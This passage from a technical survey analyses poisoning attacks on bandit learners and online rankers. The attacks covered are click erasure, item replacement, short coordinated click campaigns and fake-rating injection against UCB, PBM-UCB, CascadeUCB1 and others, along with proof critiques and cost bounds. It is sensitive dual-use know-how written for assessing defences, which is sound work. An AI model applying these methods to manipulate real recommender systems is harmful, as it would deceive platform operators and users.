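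Against PBM-UCB, the attacker applies this rule separately to each clicked item outside the protected set. This works because clicks in the position-based model are independent, so erasing the click on one item doesn't change the learner's estimates for the others.

Low examination probabilities slow the learner down. If the learner has shown an item N times, users are expected to have looked at it at least κ_K·N times, where κ_K is the probability that a user looks at the bottom position. The exploration bonus is therefore at most √((1 + ε) log t / (2κ_K²N)), and it falls below Δ₀ once N reaches (1 + ε) log t / (2κ_K²Δ₀²). With κ_K = 0.3, the learner may show an outside item 11 times as often as it would if everyone looked at the whole list. The number of clicks to erase should grow by a smaller factor, about 3.3, because most users don't look at the bottom position.

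The constants in this theorem are approximate at best, because the attack uses the same β(N) as for single arms, even though a position-corrected average can be noisier by a factor of up to 1/κ_K.

Against CascadeUCB1, the attacker moves clicks as well as erasing them. When it erases a click on an item outside the protected set, it adds a click on the first protected item further down the list. The learner then records a success for that protected item and rejections for the item the user clicked and any items in between, none of which is protected. If no protected item is further down, the attacker leaves the list without a click. Either way, no protected item gets a false rejection, which solves the problem in Wang, Balasubramanian and colleagues' example. Moving a click changes two entries instead of one, so the total number of changes may be up to twice the bound that Zuo and colleagues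 print.

The cascade proof needs one more step, because CascadeUCB1 gets no feedback on items it lists below a click. Limiting how often users look at an outside item therefore doesn't limit how often the item is listed. Zuo and colleagues use regret to limit that instead. Each appearance of an outside item adds at least p*Δ₀ to the learner's regret in the false world, and the learner's guarantee limits the total regret from that item to 12 log T/Δ₀. So the item appears at most 12 log T/(p*Δ₀²) times on average.

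The factor p* should be the probability that none of the other K − 1 items appeals to the user, because the outside item's weakness loses a click only in that case. This probability is a product of terms (1 − μ), like the factor in Kveton and colleagues' regret analysis. Zuo and colleagues instead define p* as the product of the attractions, which appears to be a slip. For lists of ten items with an attraction of 0.1 each, the corrected formula gives 0.39 and theirs gives one in a billion. Under the corrected formula, very attractive auxiliary items also weaken the guarantee, since few users read past them.

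### Attacking an unknown ranker

Zuo and colleagues' last attack doesn't require knowledge of the ranking algorithm. When a user clicks on an outside item i, the attacker erases the click with probability

(upper estimate of μᵢ − lower estimate of μₐ) / (upper estimate of μᵢ),

using whichever protected item a gives the highest value, or zero if that is negative. The estimates are averages of genuine clicks plus or minus β. According to the theorem, this works against every ranker that makes at most on the order of log T suboptimal choices. The attacker must still know which patterns of clicks the click model allows.

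The proof has a serious flaw because the attack formula has no fixed margin Δ₀. The lead it gives the target shrinks to zero as the estimates improve. For example, if an outside item has an attraction of 0.8 and the target has 0.3, an attacker with accurate estimates erases 0.5/0.8 = 62.5% of the outside item's clicks, so that item also appears to have an attraction of exactly 0.3. A learner needs about log T/g² trials to detect a lead of g, so a bound of order log T doesn't follow when the lead keeps shrinking. Liu and Shroff's attack ACE has the same weakness.

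In the cascade model, this attack also erases clicks rather than moving them, so protected items lower in the list again get false rejections. Wang, Balasubramanian and colleagues warn that reward attacks adapted from ordinary bandits are hard to prove effective across click models, because the right change to the clicks depends on the model. Their warning seems to apply here. Zuo and colleagues report no experiment with the general attack.

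The table shows the guarantees as Zuo and colleagues state them. Δₐ is the amount by which item a's attraction exceeds the target's, and the sums run over rival items. None of the attacks requires knowing the true attractions.

| Learner | What the attacker must see or know | Rounds with the target, at least | Clicks changed, order of |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB, one arm per round | chosen arm, click | T − (L − 1)(1 + 3 log T/Δ₀²) | log T · Σ(Δₐ + Δ₀)/Δ₀² |
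| PBM-UCB | list, clicks, examination probabilities | T − (L − K)(1 + ε) log T/(2κ_K²Δ₀²) | log T · Σ(1 + ε)(Δₐ + Δ₀)/(κ_K²Δ₀²) |
| CascadeUCB1 | list, position of the click | T − (L − K)·12 log T/(p*Δ₀²), on average | log T · Σ(Δₐ + Δ₀)/Δ₀² |
| Unknown ranker | list, clicks, possible click patterns | T − O(log T), on average | log T · Σ(Δₐ + 4β(1)) |

The last bound is very loose. For 100 items and δ = 0.1, 4β(1) is about 8, but the attacker can never erase more than one click each time an item appears.

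All four attacks depend on erasing genuine clicks, which requires access to the user's device, the connection or the log. Wang, Balasubramanian and colleagues compare changing clicks to the work of click farms, but these groups of paid clickers can only add clicks of their own. An assessor should therefore ask who could delete a click before the learner records it.

### What the experiments found

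Zuo and colleagues ran their attacks for 100,000 rounds on synthetic data (16 items, lists of eight) and on MovieLens film ratings (100 items, lists of ten). They compared them with a simpler attack that protects the same number of items and erases every click on the rest. The simpler attack placed the target about as often but changed more clicks, as the table shows.

| Learner | Synthetic | MovieLens |
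|---|---|---|
| PBM-UCB | 50% fewer | 40% fewer |
| CascadeUCB1 | about 30% fewer | over 50% fewer |

The attack needs less manipulation because it leaves outside items some of their clicks. It can do this only if the least attractive protected item has an attraction well above Δ₀. Raising Δ₀ still reduced the total manipulation against PBM-UCB, as a larger margin does in other attacks.

A second comparison shows why the attacker needs auxiliary items. When the attacker erased the clicks on everything except the target, the attack cost grew in proportion to T on both datasets, and the learner still rarely listed the target. The growth in cost follows from the argument about filling the list. The failure to place the target is more surprising, since an item with a few clicks should outrank items with none. Perhaps the targets received almost no clicks.

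Zuo and colleagues also tested the attack on ordinary UCB, with two arms and 10,000 rounds. The rival's mean was 0.85, the target's ranged from 0.03 to 0.15, and both Δ₀ and δ were 0.1. They report that their attack changed fewer clicks than an adapted version of the attack by Jun and colleagues, and made the learner choose the target more often. These results are hard to reconcile with the printed formulas. Even after 10,000 choices of the target, 2β(N) is about 0.07, so a target with a mean of 0.15 has a ceiling of zero throughout. Both attacks should then behave identically, because each would erase every click on the rival. The experiment may have used narrower margins than those printed in the paper.

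In *Observation-Free Attacks on Online Learning to Rank*, Chattopadhyay, Karamchandani and Moharir (2025) reran Zuo and colleagues' attacks as a benchmark for their own and reported absolute numbers. They knew of only two earlier studies of attacks on such rankers. Their test used ten films with attractions from 0.082 to 0.336, lists of three and 500,000 rounds, and they averaged the results over 50 runs.

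| Learner | Clicks changed | Regret without attack | Regret under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CascadeUCB1 | 2,927 | 2,233 | 145,700 |
| PBM-UCB | 3,432 | 2,507 | 198,900 |

The attacker changed clicks in fewer than 1% of rounds. But Δ₀ was again 0.1, which is more than the 0.082 attraction of the least attractive film that Chattopadhyay and colleagues promoted. If Zuo and colleagues' attack promoted the same films, its ceiling was zero and it erased every click on the seven others. On that assumption, a rough calculation gives about 2,700 erased clicks for CascadeUCB1 and 3,300 for PBM-UCB, close to the reported figures. The most popular film, which a third of viewers would normally click, would then have had no clicks in about 2,500 viewings. An operator who compared that with past data would almost certainly notice.

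Chattopadhyay and colleagues criticise these attacks mainly because the attacker must observe the feedback and carry out heavy computations in every round.

### Somewhere in the list or at the top

Zuo and colleagues count a round as a success if the target appears anywhere in the list, while Wang, Balasubramanian and colleagues require it to be in first place. The difference is large in the position-based model. Suppose the protected items are the three in the table and the target is the least attractive of them. The attacker doesn't change the clicks on these items, so PBM-UCB learns their true attractions and puts the target last. The attack succeeds by Zuo and colleagues' definition, but 70% of users never look at the target.

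Changing clicks can't always get the target to the top of PBM-UCB's list. At least K − 1 other items appear in a fixed share of rounds, so an attacker with a sublinear cost can't falsify their estimates for long. For the target to stay in first place, at least K − 1 other items must be no more attractive than the target. To promote the least attractive item, an attacker has to interfere in another way, such as replacing items in the list the user sees.

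In the cascade model, the order of the list doesn't affect the total number of clicks, so the target's position depends on the order the system's designer chooses. Most versions list the highest score first, which puts a weak target at the bottom. Kveton and colleagues also tried the reverse order, so that users would look at more items before clicking. With 16 items and lists of eight, this reduced regret over 100,000 rounds from 575 to 181 in one setting. A learner that uses this order would tend to put a weak target first, even though the attacker only aimed to get it into the list.

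## Ranking: attacks that need less access or less observation

Zuo and colleagues' attacker has to see every user's clicks, know the click model and delete genuine clicks before the learner records them. Few outsiders could do all of that. Other attacks require less. The attacker changes the list instead of the clicks, stops after a short time, or never sees what other users click, but each of these attacks has some other requirement.

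### Replacing items in the list

Wang, Balasubramanian and colleagues apply action poisoning to rankings. The attacker swaps some items in the learner's list before a user sees it, and the learner credits the clicks to the original items. They measure the size of the attack as the total number of items swapped across all rounds.

For lists of K items, the attacker first adds 2K − 1 items to the catalogue, all less attractive than any genuine item. K − 1 of these are fillers, which will share the list with the target. The other K are stand-ins, which must be even less attractive than the fillers. Whenever the learner lists anything other than the target or a filler, the attacker replaces it with the stand-in reserved for that position.

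Suppose users look at three positions with probabilities 1, 0.6 and 0.3, as in the previous section. The genuine items have attractions of 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, and the target is the one with 0.1. The fillers have attractions of 0.05 and 0.04, and the stand-ins have attractions of 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01.

| Position | Item in the learner's list | Item the user sees | Chance of a click |
|---|---|---|---|
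| 1 | Most popular item (0.5) | Stand-in (0.03) | 0.03 |
| 2 | Target (0.1) | Target (0.1) | 0.06 |
| 3 | Second most popular item (0.4) | Stand-in (0.01) | 0.003 |

The most popular item now seems to attract 3% of users instead of 50%. Only the target and the fillers keep their true attraction rates, so the best list appears to be the target followed by the fillers.

The attacker doesn't need to see the clicks or know the click model or the learner's algorithm. Real users produce the clicks, so the learner never receives an impossible pattern, and no protected item gets a false rejection when the attacker hides the item above it. An outside item does look slightly better at the top of the list than at the bottom, which the position-based model doesn't allow, so strictly speaking PBM-UCB's guarantee doesn't apply. This inconsistency is unlikely to help any outside item, since none ever looks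 better than the best stand-in.

According to the main theorem, the attacker can put the target in first place in T − o(T) rounds with o(T) swaps against any no-regret ranker. Wang, Balasubramanian and colleagues define this as a ranker that shows the best list, in the best order, in all but o(T) rounds. The number of swaps is at most K·R(T)/Δ, where Δ is the minimum number of clicks per round that the learner loses by listing an outside item. In the example, listing an outside item third instead of the weaker filler loses only 0.009 clicks, so the bound allows 333 swaps for each click of regret. The attractiveness values of all the planted items have to fit below that of the least attractive genuine item, which keeps the gaps small and the bound large.

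Some cascade rankers fall outside this theorem. Since order doesn't affect the number of clicks in the cascade model, a ranker can have sublinear regret without settling on an order. It might list the target in every round but seldom in first place. Wang, Balasubramanian and colleagues give a separate proof for CascadeUCB1, which sorts items by their scores. Users always look at the top item, so the learner observes a rival each time that rival holds first place. If the target leads the rival by g, the rival holds first place at most 3 + 81 log T/g² times on average. In the example, the target leads the better filler by 0.05, and the bound for that filler alone is about 450,000 rounds in a million, so the theorem shows only that the attack works eventually.

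The strongest assumption is that the attacker can plant items in the catalogue. Action attacks on single arms couldn't work when the target was the worst arm, but here the attacker can add something worse. The attacker must plant 2K − 1 items, know roughly how they rank, and control the list that every user sees. Wang, Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest using a malicious browser extension, but that would reach only the users who had installed it. Like other action poisoning, the attack fails if each click arrives with a trustworthy record of the item shown.

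The attack also greatly reduces clicks on the list as a whole. Once the learner has settled on the target and the fillers, the example list earns 0.14 clicks per user, compared with 0.80 for the best genuine list. An operator who tracks total clicks would see them fall by more than 80%.

In simulations with 50 items and lists of five, list replacement worked against five rankers, including CascadeUCB1, PBM-UCB, BatchRank and TopRank. In the cascade model, BatchRank and TopRank were slow to put the target on top. At first they placed it there in only about one round in five, the rate expected from randomly ordering the five protected items. In the position-based model, BatchRank needed around 60,000 rounds to identify the target as the best item.

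### Altering clicks briefly and then stopping

BatchRank and TopRank make decisions that they never revisit, so an attacker only has to control the clicks until they decide. Wang, Balasubramanian and colleagues use this in their second attack, called attack-then-quit. For an initial period, the attacker reports a click on the target whenever the learner lists it and no click on anything else, and then stops interfering. It reports at most one click per round, which both click models allow.

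BatchRank starts with all L items in one batch and shows each 16 log T times. It then computes a confidence interval for each item's click rate. If the intervals of some items lie entirely above those of all the others, BatchRank splits the batch, places those items above the rest, and never again compares items across the split. If no split is possible, it repeats the process with four times as many showings.

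In a run of a million rounds, the target's interval after the first stage of the attack is 0.91 to 1, and every other item's is 0 to 0.09. (The printed proof gives the target's lower limit as exactly 1, but 0.91 is enough.) BatchRank therefore puts the target in a batch of its own, in first place. A batch of one item can't split, so the target stays there until the end of the run. Genuine clicks resume when the attacker stops, but BatchRank has no step for reversing the split. The elimination learner with a Gaussian process has the same weakness.

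The theorem sets the length of the attack at 16·L·log T rounds, which is about 11,000 for L = 50 items and T = 1,000,000 rounds. With lists of five, BatchRank needs about 2,200 rounds to show every item often enough, so the attacker could stop much sooner.

For each pair of items, TopRank counts the rounds in which exactly one of the two gets a click. Once one item is far enough ahead, TopRank permanently ranks it above the other. During the attack, the target wins every comparison, even against items that the learner didn't list in that round. With a million rounds and TopRank's usual settings, 34 false clicks are enough to place the target above all other items at once. If the learner lists the target in one round out of ten, this takes about 340 rounds.

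The paper's own formula for TopRank is far more conservative and gives about 4,100 rounds. This number grows with the square of L/K, although the paper summarises it as proportional to L/K. The theorem gives a success probability above 99.7% for 50 items.

The attacker has to know which kind of ranker it faces, how many items there are and the horizon T. It also has to see the list and overwrite every click from the first round onward, but it doesn't need to know how attractive the items are. In the simulations, this attack put the target in first place in nearly every round, more often than list replacement did. But it leaves an obvious trace, because one item gets a click every time it appears and all the others get none.

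UCB rankers resist such short attacks. Wang, Balasubramanian and colleagues tried two simple versions on CascadeUCB1, CascadeKL-UCB (a variant with tighter confidence bounds) and PBM-UCB. For 2,000 rounds, the attacker either erased all clicks on other items or added clicks on the target. Neither version kept the target in first place, because a UCB ranker never discards an item for good. It eventually lists the other items again and learns from genuine clicks that they are better.

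### Attacking without seeing other users' clicks

A short attack can work on UCB learners if it first gives every arm a long record of low rewards. Xu, Kumar and Abernethy (2021), in *Observation-Free Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, showed this for learners that choose one arm per round. Their attacker sets the false rewards before the learner chooses and never sees the choice. As the first section explained, such an attacker would normally have to falsify an arm's reward in every round. Theirs falsifies rewards only at the start, reporting 0 for every arm, then 1 for the target and 0 for the rest, and then stops.

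The initial zeros make all the arms look equally bad, so the learner keeps trying them all. By the time the attacker stops, each rival has a long record of zeros. In most other attacks, the learner drops the rivals quickly, so their records are short and a few genuine rewards could correct them.

Xu and colleagues study no-regret learners whose choices depend only on each arm's average reward and on how often they have chosen it. They prove that for any such learner, there is an environment in which altering o(T) rounds makes the regret grow in proportion to T. The result covers UCB, ε-greedy and Thompson sampling. The attack can also steer these three learners to the target arm if that arm's mean reward isn't too small. Choosing arms at random is therefore not enough to protect a learner, even from an attacker who acts first. The attacker needs the mean rewards, which it can estimate from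 unaltered rewards during the opening rounds.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues adapted the attack to rankings. Their attackers are a coordinated group of users who arrive when the learner starts. They see the lists the system shows them and control their own clicks, but never see anyone else's. Chattopadhyay and colleagues present this partly as collective action that ordinary people could use to promote worthwhile content that attracts few clicks.

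The group picks K items to promote, made up of its targets and any others needed to fill the list. It also picks a threshold w that is below 1/K and slightly below the lowest attraction among these items. The table shows the attack on CascadeUCB1 in the ten-film MovieLens test from the previous section, with w = 0.08.

| Phase | Rounds | What the group does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,260 | Clicks on nothing | Each film has 3,078 rejections, and no score exceeds 0.08 |
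| 2 | 1,005 | Clicks on each promoted film in turn, for 335 rounds each | The promoted films' averages rise above 0.08 |
| 3 | 488,735 | Nothing | The other films' scores stay at or below 0.08 |

In the last phase, genuine users click on the promoted films often enough to keep those films' scores above 0.08. The learner therefore lists no other film, so it never collects the genuine clicks that would correct the false record. An unlisted film's exploration bonus grows with log t, but the group makes phase 1 long enough to allow for this growth up to round T. With probability at least 1 − K/T, the learner lists the promoted films in every round after the group stops.

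Attack-then-quit fails here because it promotes the targets too early. While the group clicks on a target at the top of the list, the learner gets no feedback on the films below, so they collect few rejections. In this test, a film with only 50 rejections would still score about 0.63, so the learner would list it again once the promoted films' inflated averages had fallen to that level.

Against PBM-UCB, group members also imitate the position bias by looking at each position with the usual probability. In phase 2, they click on every promoted film they look at. Chattopadhyay and colleagues compared their attacks with versions of attack-then-quit that lasted just as long. The table shows the learners' regret over the 500,000 rounds.

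| Attack | CascadeUCB1 | PBM-UCB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,233 | 2,507 |
| Attack-then-quit | 15,090 | 21,530 |
| Observation-free attack | 147,300 | 192,200 |
| Rounds altered in each attack | 11,265 | 12,811 |

The observation-free attacks altered less than 3% of the rounds and did about as much damage as Zuo and colleagues' attacks, in which the attacker sees all the feedback. The cascade version also worked in tests against CascadeKL-UCB and a ranker based on Thompson sampling, though without a proof for either.

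The result for PBM-UCB is slightly weaker than the theorem suggests. If the learner had listed only the three promoted films after the attack, its regret would have been at least 199,000, so it must still have shown better films occasionally. This is possibly because the first phase was too short. The printed formula gives about 17,700 rounds for these settings, but the experiment used 11,507.

The small catalogue also makes the attack look more effective. For CascadeUCB1, phase 1 lasts about L·α·log T/(K·w²) rounds, where α sets how much the learner explores and was 1.5 in the test. If the weakest promoted film had an attraction just above 0.02, w would be 0.02 and phase 1 would take 164,000 rounds, a third of the run. With 1,000 films instead of ten and w = 0.08, it would take more than a million rounds, twice the length of the run. An assessor can put the system's own catalogue size into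 the formula to help judge whether this attack is a threat.

The group also has to supply every visit during the first two phases. The proof doesn't cover genuine users arriving between these visits, or a learner that already has some data. The next table compares what the three attacks require.

| | List replacement | Attack-then-quit | Observation-free attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rankers with a proof | Any that settle on the best list in the best order, and CascadeUCB1 | BatchRank, TopRank | CascadeUCB1, PBM-UCB |
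| What the attacker controls | Every user's list, and 2K − 1 items in the catalogue | All clicks in the opening rounds | All visits in the opening rounds |
| What the attacker must know | Rough order of the planted items | Kind of ranker, number of items, horizon | Kind of ranker and its exploration setting, number of items, horizon, a lower bound on the promoted items' attraction, and the position bias for PBM-UCB |
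| Where the target ends up | First place | First place | Somewhere in the list |

### Which lists an attacker can promote

The linear attackability test shows that an attacker cannot reach some targets when arms share parameters. *Adversarial Attacks on Combinatorial Multi-Armed Bandits* (Balasubramanian, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar test for learners that choose a set of arms in each round and see a separate outcome for each arm. One example is a learner that chooses a ranked list, where the items are the arms. The attacker changes outcomes, and the attack cost is the number of changes.

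The usual definition of a successful attack is too weak for ranking. An attacker could treat every possible list as a separate arm and still meet the definition, because the total tampering would grow more slowly than T. But with 10¹⁹ lists, that total would exceed any realistic horizon. Balasubramanian and colleagues therefore call an environment polynomially attackable only if the attack starts to work after a number of rounds that is polynomial in the number of arms, the size of the sets and 1/p. Here p is the smallest chance that the learner sees the outcome of a given arm in the set it has chosen.

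The test asks whether the target set would be the best choice if every arm outside it were worthless. Write r(S) for the true expected reward of the target set S. For any other set S′, write r₀(S′) for its expected reward when all arms that S never reveals have their outcomes set to zero. The gap is

Δ = r(S) − (largest r₀(S′) over all other sets S′).

If Δ is positive, the environment is polynomially attackable, and the attacker only has to report zero for every arm outside the target set. If Δ is negative, a standard UCB learner for sets withstands every attack whose cost stays below T raised to a fixed power less than 1. For long enough horizons, it chooses the target in at most half of the rounds. The theorem doesn't cover Δ = 0, where the result depends on how the learner breaks ties. An attacker with several acceptable targets needs only one with a positive Δ.

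The gap can be negative when the learner is looking for the shortest route through a network. Each link has a length between 0 and 1, and the attacker can make links outside the target route appear to have length 1. Suppose part of the target route uses three links with a total length of 2.4, while a shortcut uses two other links. The shortcut can't appear longer than 2, so the learner will prefer it. In tests on a network from the photo site Flickr, the learner almost never chose targets of this kind, and the attack cost grew in proportion to T. These targets are protected by the limited range of each link's length, whereas in the linear model some targets are protected by shared parameters.

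A cascading ranker has no such protection. If every item outside the target list seems to get no clicks, swapping one of them into the list cannot increase the number of clicks, so the gap is never negative. It is positive if every item in the list has some attraction and none is certain to get a click. For example, a list of items with attractions of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2 gets 0.76 clicks per user on average. Replacing the weakest item with one that gets no clicks lowers this to 0.70, so the gap is 0.06.

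This holds only if the attacker accepts the list in any order. By the same calculation in the position-based model, listing those three items from weakest to strongest earns 0.59 clicks, compared with 0.80 in the best order. Hiding other items changes neither number, so the gap for the reversed list is −0.21. This agrees with the previous section's finding that changing clicks can't keep a weak item above stronger ones in PBM-UCB's list.

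The theorem also assumes that the learner still has information on how far the user read after the attacker erases a click. CascadeUCB1 lacks this information, so Zuo and colleagues' attack moves clicks down the list where it can. Even so, Balasubramanian and colleagues report that their simpler attack worked on three cascading rankers with 5,000 MovieLens films, and that the total amount of tampering grew sublinearly over time.

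### When the attacker doesn't know the environment

In linear bandits, the two-stage attack of Wang, Xu and Wang does not require knowing the true parameter, because the attacker only has to estimate the target's reward. Balasubramanian and colleagues use an artificial example to prove that when the learner chooses sets of arms, not knowing the true parameters can make an attack impossible in practice.

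The learner can choose one of n pairs of arms, and the attacker would accept any of them. One special pair earns 2 − ε, for some small ε, and every other pair earns 2 − 3ε. The learner can also choose a safe option that always earns 2 − 2ε, so only the special pair beats it. The safe option reveals no outcomes, so the attacker can't make it look worse. An attacker who knows which pair is special can succeed by hiding the rewards of all other arms.

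An attacker who doesn't know which pair is special has to make the learner try pairs until it reaches the special one. This is very slow because the learner can also choose a large set that contains one arm from every pair. The large set looks better than any single pair unless those shared arms seem almost worthless, so while the learner tries one pair, the attacker has to suppress the shared arms of all the others. Before the learner will try the next pair, the attacker must restore the apparent value of that pair's shared arm, which requires the learner to choose the large set many times. Each move to a new pair takes about 1/ε times as many rounds as the one before. With ε = 0.1, getting to the sixth pair takes on the order of 100,000 rounds.

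An attacker doesn't face this problem with cascading rankers. Almost every list has a positive gap, so the attacker can choose a suitable list without knowing any item's attraction probability. An assessor therefore can't count on keeping click rates secret to protect such a ranker.

### Rankers that use features

All the rankers above learn about each item separately. Many real systems instead predict clicks from features of the user, query or item. *Online Learning to Rank under Corruption* (2025) lists contextual cascading bandits as a separate research area. No published attack seems to steer an online ranker of this kind towards a chosen item.

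The closest work concerns federated rankers, which learn from many users' devices without collecting their raw data. Wang and Zuccon study participants who try to make such a ranker worse for everyone in *An Analysis of Untargeted Poisoning Attack and Defense Methods* (2023). *Effective and secure federated online learning to rank* (2024) describes one method, in which malicious participants click mostly on irrelevant documents and leave the features unchanged. These attacks don't promote a particular document. *Learning to Attack* (2026) tests the context attack AdvBandit on five neural learners. AdvBandit does change features, but its victims choose a single item per round.

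The results for linear contextual and Gaussian process learners therefore have no direct counterpart in ranking yet. If items share parameters, erasing clicks on one would also change the predictions for others, perhaps including the target. Attacks on some targets may therefore be impossible, as in linear bandits, but nobody has worked out which targets these are.

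## The least an attack can cost, and attackers who can only add fake data

Most of the costs given so far are upper bounds, meaning that some attack succeeds with that much tampering. To judge whether a cap on tampering would protect a system, an assessor needs a lower bound, an amount below which no attack can succeed.

### The cheapest attack on UCB

The attack of Jun and colleagues keeps each rival a fixed margin behind the target, so UCB returns to the rival about log T times. Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses*, found a cheaper method that also works when the attacker doesn't know T. (This is Shiliang Zuo, not the Zuo of the ranking attacks.) When the learner chooses a rival for the n-th time, the attacker lowers the rival's average to

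(target's average) − 2β(N) − 3σeⁿ.

UCB's exploration bonus is 3σ√(log t / n), where n is the number of times it has chosen the arm, so it can't choose a rival again until log t reaches n·e²ⁿ. That takes at least 1,600 rounds if it has chosen the rival once, and more than 10⁴⁷ if it has chosen it twice. Ignoring smaller factors, the attack's cost is of order Kσ√(log T) plus the rivals' leads over the target. A similar attack on Thompson sampling has a cost of the same order in T.

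In simulations with two arms, a million rounds, σ = 1 and a rival arm that led by 1, the changes added up to 15.9, compared with 241.7 for Jun and colleagues' attack.

To show that no attack on UCB can do much better, Zuo looks at the last round in which the learner chooses the target. If the attack succeeds, this round comes late, and the target has so many records that its bonus is close to zero. The rival's score must still be no higher than the target's. Suppose the learner has chosen the rival n times and the attacker has made changes of total size C. These changes lower the rival's average by at most C/n, which has to cancel both the rival's true lead Δ and its bonus. Ignoring noise,

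C/n ≥ Δ + 3σ√(log T / n), so C ≥ nΔ + 3σ√(n log T).

The right-hand side is smallest when n = 1, so one large change has a lower total cost than many small ones. With noise included, the theorem states that if the attack's total cost is below Δ + 0.22σ√(log T) − 1, UCB chooses the rival in more than T/26 rounds with probability 0.9. With σ = 1, this bound exceeds Δ only after about a billion rounds. The theorem therefore establishes how fast the cost must grow with T, but it is of little use to an assessor considering a particular horizon.

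For ε-greedy, the minimum cost is of order Δ log T. This learner tries the rival at random about log T times, however low its estimated reward, and the attacker has to cancel the rival's lead in each of those genuine rewards.

### Why a floor on rewards raises the cost

A single large change works only if the system accepts the altered reward. Suppose the rewards are clicks, with an average of 0.3 for the target and 0.8 for a rival, σ = 0.5 and a million rounds. Ignoring noise, the attacker would have to report a reward of about −5.3, a change of about 6.1, to stop UCB from returning to the rival after choosing it once. But clicks can't be negative, so the rival's average can't fall below zero, and UCB keeps returning to the rival until the rival's bonus drops below 0.3. That takes about 345 choices, and the attacker has to erase about 276 clicks.

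*Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) proves that some such cost is unavoidable. When all rewards lie between 0 and 1, UCB chooses every arm at least log(t/2) times by round t, whatever rewards the attacker reports. For ten arms, the proof applies from about round 650,000. The best arm therefore collects on the order of log T genuine rewards. If the total change is of lower order than log T, it shifts that arm's average by a vanishing amount, and UCB's regret stays sublinear. The paper defines a successful attack as one that makes regret grow in proportion to T. Steering the learner to a worse arm always has this effect, so the bound also applies to steering.

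### Attackers who don't know the learner

These bounds apply to attackers who can tailor their changes to UCB. In *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits*, the attacker knows only that the learner's regret is at most of order T^α, with α between ½ and 1. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 and may vary arbitrarily over time. If the target arm's reward is always at least ρ, the attacker replaces the reward of every other arm with zero, and the total change is at most of order T^α/ρ.

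No attacker who must succeed against every learner with this regret can guarantee a total change to the rewards of lower order. The proof uses Exp3, a randomised learner that lowers an arm's probability each time the arm earns less than the full reward, at a speed set by a learning rate η. Suppose that, without an attack, the rival always earns 1 and the target always earns 0.5. In each round, the rival's expected probability falls by at most η times the average amount the attacker removes. That probability has to fall from ½ almost to zero, so the attacker must remove at least about 1/(2η) in total, which is about 500 when η = 0.001. With η of order T^(−α), Exp3 still has regret of order T^α, and the minimum the attacker must remove is also of order T^α.

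In a 2023 simulation with the same two arms, Exp3 chose the target in 98.5% of a million rounds, and the changes added up to 14,500.

If the target sometimes earns nothing, lowering the rivals' rewards to zero doesn't make them worse than the target. The attacker then also raises the target's reward to at least t^(α+c−1) in round t, for some c it chooses. The increases add up to order T^(α+c), and the learner chooses rivals on the order of T^(1−c) times. Setting these equal gives c = (1 − α)/2 and a cost of order T^((1+α)/2). For α = ½ that is T^(3/4), while the lower bound is √T. For a million rounds, ignoring constants, these are about 32,000 and 1,000. The paper does not determine which is closer to the true minimum.

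In the hardest simulated case, the target's reward was always 0 and the rival's was always 1. The attack's changes totaled 114,000, of which about 76,000 lowered the rival's reward, and Exp3 chose the target in 92.4% of rounds.

### Adding records instead of changing them

A restaurant owner can't edit other people's ratings but can post new ones from fake accounts. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* models this kind of attacker. Each fake record contains an arm and a reward within the valid range, and the learner treats it as a genuine round. The attacker can pick any arm, even one the learner didn't just choose. The paper measures attack cost both by the number of fake records and by the total distance between their rewards and the true means.

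The main attack on UCB, simultaneous injection, has three steps:

1. For each rival, the attacker waits until the learner has log T/δ₀² records of it, where δ₀ is a setting the attacker chooses.
2. It computes a threshold ℓ = (target's average) − 2β(N) − 3σδ₀.
3. It adds a batch of records with the lowest valid reward, r_min, until the rival's average is down to ℓ. If the rival has n records with average m, this takes n(m − ℓ)/(ℓ − r_min) fake ones.

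The wait in step 1 makes the effect last. The learner can't choose the rival again until the rival's bonus reaches 3σδ₀, which takes until round exp(nδ₀²). With n = log T/δ₀², that round is T, so one batch of fake records per rival is enough. The number of fake records is of order log T.

With a million rounds, σ = 0.5 and δ₀ = 0.2, the attacker waits for 346 records. If the target is worth 0.6 and the rival 0.8, and the attacker can ignore the allowance 2β(N), the threshold is 0.3 and the attacker must add a batch of 577 fake zeros. An attacker able to erase clicks could reach the same threshold by erasing about 173. The attacker can vary the fake ratings to make them look more natural, but needs 865 of them if they average 0.1 instead of 0.

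The attack requires ℓ to be above r_min, so it can't promote a target whose mean is close to r_min. In the example, the target's mean must be well above 0.3. Setting δ₀ = 0.1 would halve the margin but lengthen the wait to 1,382 records. The theorem makes the stronger assumption that the target's mean exceeds r_min by 3β(1) + 3σδ₀. For ten arms with σ = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, 3β(1) alone is about 5.4, so no click rate can satisfy this. The paper suggests instead checking a weaker condition at the moment of injection, which amounts to checking that ℓ is above r_min.

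A sudden batch of hundreds of bad ratings might set off an alarm. A second version, periodic bounded injection, adds at most f records per rival at a time and computes how long it can pause before the learner would return to that rival. The paper gives it the same guarantee, but the proof assumes that the first batch puts the rival behind the target. For example, adding ten zeros to 346 records that average 0.8 lowers the average only to 0.78. The rival would still be ahead of a target worth 0.6, so the guarantee wouldn't hold.

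In the experiments, UCB chose among ten films with rewards based on MovieLens ratings, and the attacker promoted the least popular film. Over a million rounds, both versions of the attack made the learner choose that film 99.68% of the time. Nearly all the other rounds came from the waiting periods, since nine rivals with 346 records each make up 0.31% of the total. The periodic version used batches of ten, and the learner never returned to a rival after its first batch, so the flaw in the proof didn't affect the result. When the attacker added the same records at random times, the learner chose the target in only 0.02% of rounds, because a popular rival may have hundreds of thousands of genuine records by the time a late batch arrives.

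Genuine ratings can also undo the attack if they keep arriving for arms that the learner hasn't chosen, for example from diners who found a restaurant on their own. If these ratings arrive at a steady rate, the number of fake ratings the attacker needs may grow in proportion to T.

### Polluting the log before the learner starts

Most of the 577 fake zeros in the example cancel genuine ratings that came in during the wait. If the attacker could add its records first, about 86 zeros would be enough to keep the rival's score below 0.6.

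Many systems offer this opportunity because they start a learner from a log of past interactions. Zeng and colleagues study an attacker who adds as few valid records as possible to this log, aiming to make UCB choose the target in every later round.

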